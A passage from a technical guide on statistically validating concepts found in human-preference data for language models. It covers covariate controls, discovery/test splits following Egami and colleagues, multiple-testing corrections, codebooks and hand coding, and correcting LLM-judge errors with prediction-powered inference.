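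Dividing prompts into fine categories makes the shortage worse. Bhalla and colleagues, who estimate effects separately for groups of similar prompts, found that a group often contains only about 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 247,000 pairs, a group that size has 247 pairs, and a concept active in 13% of them would appear in about 32, giving its estimated effect a standard error of 18 points. Coarse categories avoid this but may put "a formal outfit" and "an ethical wardrobe" in the same group, which leaves the confounding in place. A more direct way to control for the suspected cause is to have a judge rate how well each response addresses the prompt and adjust for the difference in ratings.

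### Which covariates to include

A validation should try at least five covariates, and they don't all enter the regression in the same way.

| Covariate | How to include it | A likely reason if the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Difference in word count, or only pairs of similar length | Annotators were rewarding longer or shorter answers |
| Response-generating model | A strength for each model, subtracted within the pair | Annotators preferred certain models for other reasons |
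| Prompt type | A separate effect for each type | The effect belongs to a few kinds of prompt, or opposite effects cancel |
| Annotator | A separate effect for each person, pooled | A few prolific annotators produced it |
| Source dataset | A separate effect for each source | It reflects how one dataset was made |

Which model wrote a response matters most when responses come from many models, as on LMArena. If weaker models refuse more often, the estimated penalty for refusing will include a penalty for being weak. Movva and colleagues found signs that refusals and measured strength are closely linked. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusals, 16 of 30 models shifted by at least 50 points on Elo, the rating scale LMArena uses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A regression can separate the two penalties by including s_A − s_B, the difference in estimated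 strength between the models that wrote the two responses. The concept's estimated effect then depends on whether a model does worse when it refuses than its usual record would suggest. This covariate is unnecessary in Community Alignment because one model wrote every response.

The same covariate matters when language models are the judges. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, a feature about fulfilling or refusing harmful requests was active. Some of its apparent bias toward OpenAI's models may therefore come from judging refusals differently than people do.

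When an effect is no longer statistically significant after a covariate is added, the developer should check both the estimate and its confidence interval before dropping the concept. If the estimate moves to zero and the interval stays narrow, the covariate probably accounts for the association. If the estimate barely moves but the interval becomes much wider, the concept and the covariate overlap too much to separate their effects with this data. An effect that moves to zero may also have worked through the covariate. If annotators dislike refusals because refusals are short, controlling for length removes the effect, but a model trained on the data may still learn to refuse less.

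An effect is more convincing if it remains after controlling for a well-chosen covariate. On LMArena, avoiding sexual content lowers the win rate by 14 points, which might only reflect a penalty for refusals. Movva and colleagues controlled for the refusal feature, and the effect remained. They then removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused, and the effect didn't change. Users seem to have voted for the sexual content itself, and not only against refusals.

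## Separating the data used to find concepts from the data used to test them

An effect can remain after adding every control variable and still be due to chance, because developers tend to notice concepts that happen to look impressive in the data at hand. The usual protection is to find concepts in one part of the data and test them in another. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) explains why text analysis needs this split more than most research does. The published version (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) has the same title and some different results.

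### The codebook function

A regression can't use raw text, so researchers first compress each text into a few values. Egami and colleagues call the rule that does this the codebook function, g:

zᵢ = g(textᵢ)

The function g turns text into one or more numbers, and the only formal requirement is that the same text always gets the same value. In a spam filter, g turns an email into 0 or 1. To study whether voters like lawyers, a researcher might use a g that returns 1 if a candidate's biography contains a phrase such as "attorney" or "law school", and 0 otherwise. In WIMHF, Movva and colleagues' method, g takes two responses and returns 32 numbers.

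No collection of texts has a single correct g. If canvassers knock on doors and encourage people to vote, a researcher could code the replies by tone, by topic or by whether they mention privacy, depending on the question. Given a question, four properties make one g better than another:

- *Interpretability*: readers can understand what g measures.
- *Theoretical interest*: the measure bears on the question, ideally with a large effect.
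- *Fidelity*: the label matches the texts, so a reader who goes from one to the other isn't surprised. WIMHF's fidelity score is one way to measure this.
- *Tractability*: people or computers can apply g accurately with the resources they have.

A narrow label such as "declines and offers no alternative" is more likely to be accurate and to hold up in new data than a broad one such as "is unhelpful", though the broad label makes the finding sound more important.

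A concept can also apply to many collections even though each needs its own codebook. A researcher might look for right-wing populism in American editorials by measuring affection for Donald Trump, but hostility to the European Union would be a better indicator in British ones. A score of 0.9 means something different in each country, so Egami and colleagues suggest testing whether an effect has the same sign in both places, rather than the same size. The same advice makes sense for preference datasets that each have their own autoencoder.

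### Two problems with using the same texts twice

The first problem is overfitting, or mistaking a chance pattern in one sample for a general one. Any study can overfit, but researchers who work with text can change what their variables mean as well as which ones they include. They usually have to, since finding a good g takes several attempts. People are also good at explaining a pattern after they have seen it, so Egami and colleagues warn that validating the concept may not be enough. For example, raters may all see the shared idea in a feature about rhetorical questions, and its label may be accurate, even though its association with winning is an accident of the sample.

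The second problem is that learning g from the results can make one unit's outcome depend on which treatment the other units received, even if the units never interact. Experiments normally assume no such dependence.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an instruction to "be careful" makes a model's answers more cautious. The developer picks two of three answers at random to get the instruction. On a caution scale from 0 to 10, answer 1 would score 5 with the instruction and 4 without it, answer 2 would score 9 and 6, and answer 3 would score 3 and 2. The discovery method sorts the scores, cuts them at the widest gap and calls the upper group "cautious". The effect is the share of cautious answers with the instruction minus the share without it.

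| Answers with the instruction | Scores of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Learned "cautious" group | Effect with learned g | Effect if 5 or more always counts as cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5, 9, 2 | Answer 2 | +50 points | +100 points |
| 1 and 3 | 5, 6, 3 | Answers 1 and 2 | −50 points | −50 points |
| 2 and 3 | 4, 9, 3 | Answer 2 | +50 points | +50 points |

Answer 1 has the same text in the first two rows but counts as cautious only in the second. The difference comes entirely from which of the other answers got the instruction.

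With the fixed rule in the last column, the estimates are noisy but average 33 points, which is the true effect because the instruction moves one answer in three past the threshold for "cautious". With the learned rule, "cautious" means something different from row to row, so there is no true effect to compare the estimates with and no way to tell whether the method is biased.

In Egami and colleagues' example, four people write about politics. Who receives the treatment determines whether the researcher finds two topics or four, so even the number of categories depends on chance. They called this an "analyst-induced SUTVA violation" in the 2018 version of their paper, where SUTVA stands for the stable unit treatment value assumption. In the 2022 version, they renamed it the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference with Latent Variables".

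The second problem disappears if every possible assignment would lead to the same g. This may be nearly true of a very large dataset with a few obvious concepts, but it is hard to establish, and it would not prevent overfitting, which is probably the bigger worry for most developers.

### Splitting the sample

Both problems have the same remedy, which is to fix g before looking at the data that will provide the estimate. A researcher could write the codebook before reading anything, but would then miss whatever they hadn't thought of. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data instead:

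1. Divide the texts at random into a discovery set and a test set, with half in each by default.
2. Explore the discovery set freely, fitting as many models as necessary, and choose a g.
3. Label the concepts, validate them, and write down the labels, some example texts and the planned tests.
4. Apply g to the test set once and estimate the effects.
5. Check that the labels also fit the texts in the test set, without changing anything.
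6. If possible, repeat the study with new data.

Researchers must not look at the test set, even when deciding how to clean the text. A survey firm or another third party can hold it to make this credible. The test set should represent the population of interest. The discovery set is less restricted and can include texts from other sources if they are similar enough to help.

Machine learning researchers often get more out of their data with cross-validation, which repeats the split several times so that every item is used for testing at some point. This doesn't work well when people help find the concepts. A researcher can't forget what they saw in the first round, and each round may produce different concepts, in which case the results can't be averaged.

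The main drawback of splitting the data is lower statistical power. Halving the data multiplies standard errors by √2, or about 1.41. If a concept is active in 400 pairs of responses, the standard error of its change in win rate is about 5 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 32 concepts, the estimated change must be at least about 16 points to be statistically significant, or 22 points with half the pairs. But a developer who uses the discovery set to narrow the list to five concepts needs to correct for only five tests, which lowers the threshold to 18 points.

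A split gives a fair test of the concepts a researcher finds, but the choice of concepts may also depend on the split. Egami and colleagues fitted topic models to repeated random samples of the political blogs that Chuang and colleagues used in their study of reruns. The average share of a topic about Barack Obama or about war was reasonably stable with samples of 5,000 posts but less so with 1,000. The estimated differences between liberal and conservative blogs varied substantially between samples.

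### Prison sentences and consumer complaints

The first application is about attitudes to immigration. Respondents read about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally. Some learned that he had served two earlier prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and had been deported, while the others learned that he had never been in prison. Respondents then explained in their own words what should happen to him, and a structural topic model grouped the explanations.

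Egami and colleagues started with responses from a telephone survey in 2000, then ran a new experiment with 1,299 people, which they expected to be the last. They labeled the topics using three categories chosen in advance: prison, deportation and permission to stay. When they opened the test set, some of the labels didn't fit the texts. Changing the labels after seeing the test set would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they recruited another 1,094 people and began again. This time, two members of the team labeled the topics independently and then compared their labels.

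In the final test set, people who read about the criminal record wrote more about deportation and the maximum punishment. The others wrote more about letting the man stay or said it depended on the circumstances. The earlier experiments had similar results, even though each used a different g.

Splitting a dataset takes discipline and leaves less data for each step. A developer working with a public preference dataset usually can't get more judgments from the same annotators, so it may be wise to divide the data into three parts and keep one in reserve in case the first test exposes a bad label.

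In the second application, the researchers studied which features of a complaint to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency, lead to a prompt response from the company. They used 10% of the 113,424 complaints to discover features and the other 90% to estimate their effects. The uneven split makes sense because about 11,000 complaints are plenty for discovery.

The two versions of the paper disagree about one of the main results. In 2018, Egami and colleagues reported eight features and found that detailed complaints were *more* likely to get a prompt response. In 2022, they reported five features and found that detailed complaints were *less* likely to get one. The top words for the two "detailed" features overlap heavily and include "letter", "request" and "time". In the later version, they suggest that companies have to handle such complaints case by case, which takes longer.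 That is plausible, but they could have explained the opposite result just as easily by saying that companies can act faster when they have all the documents.

One possible reason for the reversal is that the regression estimates each feature's effect with the others held constant, and the other features had changed. The reversal occurred even though both estimates came from held-out test sets. Splitting the data protects against chance patterns, but it doesn't make a result robust to a different choice of g.

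### Discovering which features of a text have an effect

The complaints study uses a method that Fong and Grimmer introduced in 2016 for experiments in which the text is the treatment, such as showing people different biographies of a candidate and asking how much they like each one. As Egami and colleagues describe it, the method, called the supervised Indian buffet process, looks for features that help to explain both the words in a text and people's responses to it:

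zᵢₖ ~ Bernoulli(πₖ)

xᵢ ~ Normal(zᵢA, σ²I)

yᵢ ~ Normal(zᵢβ, 1/τ)

Here zᵢₖ is 1 if text i has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, and πₖ is how common the feature is. The vector xᵢ holds the text's standardised word counts, A records which words go with each feature, and yᵢ is the response. The effects of the features are in β, and σ² and 1/τ are the amounts of noise in the words and responses.

The features are binary and can occur in any combination, so a researcher can ask what happens if one changes and the others stay the same. Topic shares don't allow this, because they have to add up to 1.

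Using the responses helps the method find features that matter, but makes overfitting likely. Fong and Grimmer therefore learn the features from a discovery set, then use only the words of the test texts to infer which features each one contains. If the test responses influenced that inference, texts that people liked would tend to be assigned the features that people were expected to like. An ordinary linear regression on the test set then estimates the effects.

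Even this design doesn't prove that a feature causes the response. Fong and Grimmer later found that such causal claims need assumptions like those that rule out omitted-variable bias in observational research. As Egami and colleagues summarise them, the text's unmeasured features must either be unrelated to the measured one or have no effect on the response. Randomly assigning whole texts doesn't ensure this. If biographies that mention military service also tend to mention medals, an experiment can't separate their effects unless it measures both.

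An unmeasured confounder, irrelevance to the prompt, may explain the sustainability penalty in Community Alignment. If so, the penalty would still appear in a held-out half of the data, because confounding produces a real pattern rather than a chance one.

### How the judgments get back into WIMHF

WIMHF avoids part of the problem because it learns its features without using the judgments. The features still depend on which responses are in the dataset, but this mainly limits how well the results generalize to different kinds of responses.

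Researchers use the judgments again when they rank the concepts. Movva and colleagues selected the ten features with the largest coefficients in each dataset, both to compare WIMHF with another method and to choose concepts for outside experts to rate. They then tested whether those ten features predicted the judgments. If both steps use the same pairs, the test favors features that reached the top ten partly by luck.

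The October 2025 version of the paper reports fidelity scores on held-out pairs and predictions about individual annotators on held-out conversations. It doesn't specify which pairs were used to estimate the coefficients, or whether the ranking and the later tests used different pairs. It is safest to assume that the coefficients were estimated from the same data that determined the ranking.

How much this matters depends on the correction for multiple tests. Suppose none of 32 independent concepts has any real association with the judgments, and a developer tests each at the usual 5% level. The chance of at least one false finding is

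1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

Looking only at the top results doesn't reduce this chance, since the false findings will be among them. A Bonferroni correction for all 32 tests lowers it to about 5%. If the developer picks the top ten and corrects for only ten tests, the chance is 1 − 0.995³², or about 15%.

Movva and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction in their main results. For LMArena, a concept needs a p-value below 0.0023, which is 5% divided by the 22 features with passing labels. The correction accounts for every feature they tested, so readers can pick out the largest effects from those tables without invalidating the significance tests.

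The correction doesn't adjust the effect sizes themselves. The largest of 32 null effects will typically be about 2.3 standard errors from zero, or 11.5 points for a concept that is active in 400 pairs. Real effects at the top of a ranking are exaggerated for the same reason. This exaggeration hardly matters for the 31-point penalty for refusals on LMArena. Even if only 1,600 pairs contributed to it, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the effect would be 12 standard errors from zero. The exaggeration matters much more for a rare concept with an effect of 10 or 15 points.

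A developer can get an unbiased estimate fairly easily by holding out the judgments for half of the pairs. The autoencoder can still learn features from all the responses, so it loses no training data. The developer then ranks the concepts with the remaining judgments and estimates the effects of the selected concepts with the held-out ones. This doesn't work for Inverse Constitutional AI and other methods that start from the judgments, which have to be run entirely on the discovery set.

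### The same sign in both halves

Bhalla and colleagues also split their data, but they use both halves to filter results rather than reserving one for a final test. They search 416,768 combinations of a response concept and a group of pairs, and keep those whose effect has the same sign in both halves.

A null combination passes half the time, so about 208,000 would get through even if none of the effects were real.

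The check is even weaker for the combinations that people will look at. Let z₁ and z₂ be the effects in the two halves, divided by their standard errors. With halves of equal size, the effect in the full data is s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 standard errors. Define the disagreement between the halves as d = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Then

z₁ · z₂ = (s² − d²)/2

so the signs match whenever d is smaller than s in absolute value. For a null effect, d follows a standard normal distribution whatever the value of s. A null combination that happens to reach s = 2 will therefore pass 95% of the time. About 19,000 null combinations would get that far by chance, and the sign check would remove fewer than one in twenty of them. It mostly discards combinations that would have ranked near the bottom anyway.

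A lenient rule is reasonable for suggesting hypotheses, since a false lead wastes only some reading time. A developer who plans to delete or relabel data based on the results needs a stricter one. The best choice also depends on whether anyone changed the list of concepts after seeing which responses won.

If the list was fixed beforehand, no split is necessary. Bhalla and colleagues form their groups of pairs without using the winners, and they already calculate a test statistic for every combination. A Bonferroni correction for all 416,768 would require an effect of about 5.3 standard errors. A less severe option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method does this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

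p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · q/m

where q is the acceptable share. The first k results pass. With q = 5% and 4,000 passing combinations, the weakest would need to be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. The usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which may not hold for overlapping concepts.

If a developer has read the top results, merged two groups or rewritten a label to fit the results, nobody can calculate how many alternatives they considered. The second half of the data then has to serve as a held-out test set. The developer might choose 20 combinations from the first half, predict the sign of each effect, and require each effect in the second half to be at least 2.8 standard errors in the predicted direction. This is a Bonferroni correction for 20 one-sided tests at the 5% level. A null effect would pass 0.25% of the time, compared with 50% if only the sign had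 to match.

### Splitting by annotator and prompt

Splitting the pairs at random can put closely related records in both halves. Suppose that in each of 2,000 pairs, only one response uses emojis. One annotator judged 500 of these pairs and always voted against the emojis, while everyone else is indifferent. Overall, the win rate is 25 points lower for responses with emojis than for those without. After a random split, each half will contain about 250 of this annotator's judgments and show a gap of about 25 points. The second half will therefore appear to replicate the finding, even though the whole gap comes from one person's taste.

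Putting all of an annotator's judgments in the same half of the data exposes the problem. If each half still has 1,000 pairs, the effect will be about −50 points in one half and zero in the other. Splitting by annotator tests whether a pattern extends to new people, which is usually what a developer wants to know. Movva and colleagues split annotators this way to check their estimates of how much people disagree, but they don't report a similar check for the average effects.

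Prompts cause the same difficulty. In Community Alignment, each prompt has four responses, and pairing the winner with each loser gives three records that share a response. Later turns of a conversation also repeat the earlier ones. All records from one conversation should therefore stay together, and so should conversations that start from nearly identical prompts. To find these, a developer can embed the prompts, link any two whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each linked set as one prompt. Reading some test prompts next to their closest matches in the discovery set is a useful check on whether the threshold was strict enough.

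When annotators write their own prompts, splitting the data by annotator also separates most of the prompts. When many annotators judge the same prompts, the developer can split both the annotators and the prompts in half. The discovery set then contains the first group's judgments on the first half of the prompts, and the test set contains the second group's judgments on the second half. This discards about half of the pairs, so it works best for large datasets.

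The standard errors need to reflect the grouping as well. If each annotator contributes m judgments and the correlation between two judgments by the same person is ρ, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent judgments by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Suppose each annotator makes 200 judgments, and judgments by the same annotator have a correlation of only 0.02. The variance is then about 5 times what it would be if the judgments were independent, so the true standard error is 2.2 times the usual one. Resampling whole annotators instead of single judgments gives a better estimate of the standard error. With this correlation, adding annotators to the test set usually improves precision more than collecting more judgments from the same people.

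## Measuring a discovered concept with human labels and error correction

A developer who trusts a concept will usually want to know how common it is and whether it is more common in some parts of the data than in others. The feature that suggested the concept has a value for every pair, but those values can be a poor measure of the concept even when the concept is a good one. For example, WIMHF's feature for refusals represents a difference between two responses, so it will probably be close to zero when both refuse. Its input also leaves out the prompt, so "No, I won't help you" may look the same whether it answers the user or is a line in a play that the user asked for. Movva and colleagues describe their labels as "only a starting point" and advise reading pairs with a range of feature values.

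### Autoencoders find concepts better than they detect them

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A concept counts as unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to their question. For example, a researcher may be familiar with the idea of surprise but not know beforehand that it draws readers to a headline.

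Two large evaluations tested autoencoders on known concepts. One used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's original activations, even when training data was scarce or contained mistakes. The other evaluation covered 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the autoencoder, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. These results make sense because an autoencoder can't add information about a text to the activations it started from.

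For unknown concepts, Peng and colleagues cite a study of headlines and congressional speeches in which an autoencoder produced more concepts that significantly predicted a headline's engagement or a speaker's party than topic models or direct prompting did. In another study, a feature for "rabbit" was active before a language model began the second line of a couplet, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and further experiments confirmed this.

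The positive evidence is less systematic than the negative evidence, and Movva also led the headline study. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that later work has had more success with known concepts, especially where cost matters, and that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem. Their practical advice still holds. Once a concept has a name, researchers can code the texts for it directly and stop using the feature. A feature that misses half of the refusals then doesn't affect the estimate. But discovery can still miss a concept entirely, and coding the texts for named concepts won't reveal the omission.

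### From a broad idea to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. Here they are for refusals:

| Level | What it is | For "refuses the request" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to an idea | Declining, evading, lecturing, helping only in part, being unable to help |
| Systematized concept | The definition that one study adopts | The response declines to do all or a substantial part of what the user asked, whatever the reason |
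| Indicator | A rule for scoring cases | A written codebook that people or an LLM judge apply to the prompt and response |
| Scores | The results | 1 or 0 for each response |

Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid if its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of the systematized concept. Someone who thinks a stern warning is a kind of refusal therefore disagrees with the definition above, and more accurate coding won't resolve that disagreement.

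*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) points out that most earlier lists of refusals cover things a model should not do, such as helping with a crime, and leave out things it cannot do, such as answering an unanswerable question. The paper sorts both kinds into 16 categories. LMArena users may well forgive one kind more readily than the other, so a developer might want to code them separately. The paper also distinguishes whether a response refuses from whether it should refuse. Coders who mix the two may fail to count a refusal because they approve of it.

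Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Pasting the label "refuses user's request" into a judge's prompt does this, because it leaves the definition to the judge. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives a template that helps avoid this: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". For example, a developer might measure the share of pairs in LMArena in which at least one response refuses.

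### Writing a codebook and coding a sample

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) recommends a format that both people and language models can read, with a definition, rules about what to include and exclude, and optional examples with explanations. Its advice is that researchers can't skip or automate this stage. An entry for refusals could look like this:

- *Definition*: the response declines to do all or a substantial part of what the user asked.
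- *Include*: flat refusals, refusals that suggest something else, and statements that the model is unable to do the task.
- *Exclude*: full answers with a warning, questions asking the user to clarify, wrong answers, and refusals spoken by a fictional character.
- *Borderline example*: a user asks for five insults and gets two mild ones with an apology. Code this as a refusal, because most of the task is missing.

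The developer writes the codebook using the discovery half of the data, then draws a random sample from the other half. At least two people code the sample independently, without seeing which response won, the feature's value or the judge's answer. They should code each response separately, so that refusals are recorded even when both responses in a pair refuse.

Simple percentage agreement makes coders look good when a concept is rare. Suppose each of two coders finds a refusal in 80 of 500 pairs, and they agree on 65 of those pairs. They disagree on 30 pairs, so they agree on 94%. But if each had picked 80 pairs at random, they would still have agreed on about 73%. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

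α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.06/0.269 ≈ 0.78

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders should report the alpha calculated before they discuss their differences, since agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the codebook is clear.

Human labels aren't necessarily correct. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers coded the texts without discussing them, and gave the same codebooks to 13 language models and a group of crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on the texts that people also disagreed on. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among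 people and between people and models.

This is good evidence that many apparent judge errors come from unclear texts or rules. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several language models and having people review the texts on which they disagree. This improves a codebook efficiently, but the final estimate needs a fresh random sample because the reviewed texts are unusually difficult.

The developer can now test the feature and an LLM judge against the hand codes. In this invented sample of 500 pairs, the coders settle on 75 pairs with a refusal:

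| | Pairs flagged | Also flagged by the coders | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature (any nonzero value) | 80 | 45 | 60% | 56% |
| LLM judge | 105 | 60 | 80% | 57% |

The judge measures refusals better here because it finds more of them with about the same precision. The feature's total is closer to the coders' 75, but only because the refusals it misses nearly cancel out its false alarms.

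### How judge errors distort comparisons

If the true share of pairs with a concept is θ, the share that a judge reports is

p = θ · r + (1 − θ) · f

where r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate, the share of pairs without the concept that it flags anyway. When r and f are the same in two groups, the difference the judge reports between them is (r − f) times the true difference. A judge with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate will therefore shrink every difference by a fifth, but it will get the direction right.

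Error rates that differ between datasets are much more dangerous. Suppose 12% of the answers in dataset A and 10% of those in dataset B are refusals. The judge's recall is 90% in both, but B has many cautious answers that the judge mislabels as refusals, so its false positive rate is 5% in A and 15% in B. It will label 15.2% of A and 22.5% of B as refusals. With 10,000 answers in each dataset, the measured difference has the wrong sign and is about 13 standard errors from zero.

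The same thing can happen when the groups are winning and losing responses. If annotators dislike curt answers and the judge tends to mistake curt answers for refusals, losing responses will get more false positives. The judge's codes will then make the penalty for refusing look larger than it is, or show a penalty where none exists.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two judges marked answers to biology questions by two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened this apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. That correction divides the reported difference by r − f, so it can enlarge the difference but can't reverse its sign unless r − f is negative.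 Correcting each model with its own hand-marked answers put Gemma ahead, but the estimated leads of 14.9 and 13.7 points were too large. Fiedler recommends estimating r − f for each group and weakening the claim if r − f is low or clearly differs between groups.

Conclusions can also depend on which model labels the data and how the prompt is worded. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) replicated 37 labeling tasks from published research with 18 language models and several prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared the results with those from human labels. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small ones about half the time. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, at least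 one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect.

The 94.4% is less surprising given that each hypothesis had dozens of combinations and only one had to fail. It mostly shows how easily someone could cheat. The 31% is more worrying for honest researchers, although some of these errors were in results close to the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%. The models tested went up to GPT-4o, so current ones should do better, but Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier. Careful prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so it can't replace hand coding.

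The examples in a codebook can also bias the labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that decided whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. When most of the examples in its prompt were acceptable answers, its acceptance rate rose to 29.5 points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 on another. Prompts with an equally large majority of unacceptable answers had no such effect. The experiment didn't cover judges that compare two responses, but balancing positive and negative examples and repeating the coding with several sets of examples both take little effort.

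### Subtracting the judge's error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine codes with a few hand codes. Their method estimates the judge's average error from the hand-coded sample and subtracts it:

θ̂ = (judge's share in all N pairs) − (judge's share − people's share in the n hand-coded pairs)

Suppose the judge finds refusals in 20% of 10,000 pairs. In the random sample of 500 pairs above, people found refusals in 15% of pairs and the judge found them in 21%. The judge overstated the share by 6 points there, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 20 − 6 = 14%. This correction works however inaccurate the judge is, provided that the sample is random and nobody used it to adjust the judge's prompt.

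The 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 · √(s²_error/n + s²_judge/N)

where s²_error is the variance of the judge's code minus the human code, and s²_judge is the variance of the judge's codes. The judge flagged 45 pairs that people didn't, and missed 15 that people flagged, so the two disagree on 12% of the sample. The error variance is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164, and the judge's variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The margin of error is then

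1.96 · √(0.1164/500 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 0.031

which gives an interval of about 10.9% to 17.1%. (The formula treats the 500 pairs as separate from the 10,000, but the overlap makes little difference here.) The 15% and 21% aren't enough to work this out. If the judge had found every refusal that people found, plus 30 false ones, the margin would be 2.2 points. If the two had never flagged the same pair, it would be 5.3.

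The correction removes the bias, but in this example it is no more precise than using the 500 hand codes alone:

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20.0% | 0.8 |
| Hand codes alone | 15.0% | 3.1 |
| Solving p = θr + (1 − θ)f for θ | 13.6% | 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.0% | 3.1 |
| PPI++ | 14.5% | 2.5 |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin, and its interval is the only one that excludes the other methods' estimate of about 14%. The third row is the older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no codes in large samples, this correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference.

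As *PPI++* (2023) points out, the original prediction-powered interval can even be wider than the one from hand codes alone if the judge is poor. PPI++ avoids this by trusting the judge only as much as it deserves:

θ̂ = (people's share in the sample) + λ · (judge's share in all pairs − judge's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.5, so the estimate is 15 + 0.5 × (20 − 21) = 14.5%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning that the number of hand codes needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the judge's codes and people's. R² is 0.37 in this example, so about 315 hand codes with the judge's help are as good as 500 without it. People still have to do most of the coding.

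### Why the sampling probabilities have to be known

A developer usually wants to compare groups as well as estimate one share. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the correction to regression with a method called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each text's unknown human code with

Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) · (Yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

Here ĝᵢ is a prediction of the human code, based on the judge's code and any other useful information. Rᵢ is 1 if people coded the text and 0 if they didn't, Yᵢ is their code, and πᵢ is the probability that the text entered the hand-coded sample. To keep a text's own code from influencing its prediction, the method divides the texts into parts and predicts the codes in each part with a model fitted on the others.

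In the refusal example, π is 500/10,000 = 0.05, so each error in the sample stands for 20 errors in the dataset. If ĝ is the judge's code, a false alarm gets the value 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and a missed refusal gets 20. These values make no sense for a single pair, but the average over all 10,000 pairs is exactly 14%. Regressing the values on the source dataset compares the sources without requiring the judge to be equally accurate in each.

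The sampling probabilities don't have to be equal. To see more refusals, a developer might hand-code 250 of the 2,000 pairs that the judge flagged and 250 of the 8,000 that it didn't. Suppose people find 143 refusals in the flagged group and 10 in the other. Treating these as a simple random sample would give a refusal rate of 153/500, or about 31%. Weighting each pair by 1/π, which is 8 for the flagged pairs and 32 for the rest, gives (143 × 8 + 10 × 32)/10,000 = 14.6%. The developer couldn't calculate these weights if the coders had picked pairs that looked interesting, because the sampling probabilities would be unknown.

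Every text also needs some chance of selection. A sample of flagged pairs alone can't reveal how many refusals the judge missed.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a judge that was right 90% of the time produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common categories were in 17 real datasets, using 100 human labels for each. For misinformation, estimates from the uncorrected labels of a model with 78% accuracy were off by 9 percentage points on average, and fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the true value. With the correction, 96% of the intervals contained it, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone.

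Baumann and colleagues found that corrections of this kind brought false positives down to the expected level but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This increase mostly reflects the real uncertainty that comes with having few human labels. Collecting more labels or finding a better judge would reduce it.

Design-based supervised learning is for concepts that are the outcome of a regression, but in preference data the concept is usually the predictor. One workaround is to estimate the corrected share of pairs in which only the winner refuses and the corrected share in which only the loser does. If these are 4% and 8%, then when only one response refuses, the refusing response wins a third of the time, or 4/(4 + 8). This simple version doesn't control for response length.

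### When coders disagree for good reason

All of these corrections treat the human label as the right answer, which is questionable for a concept such as "sounds preachy". Two labelers may disagree because one overlooked a sentence, or because they have different ideas of what counts as preachy.

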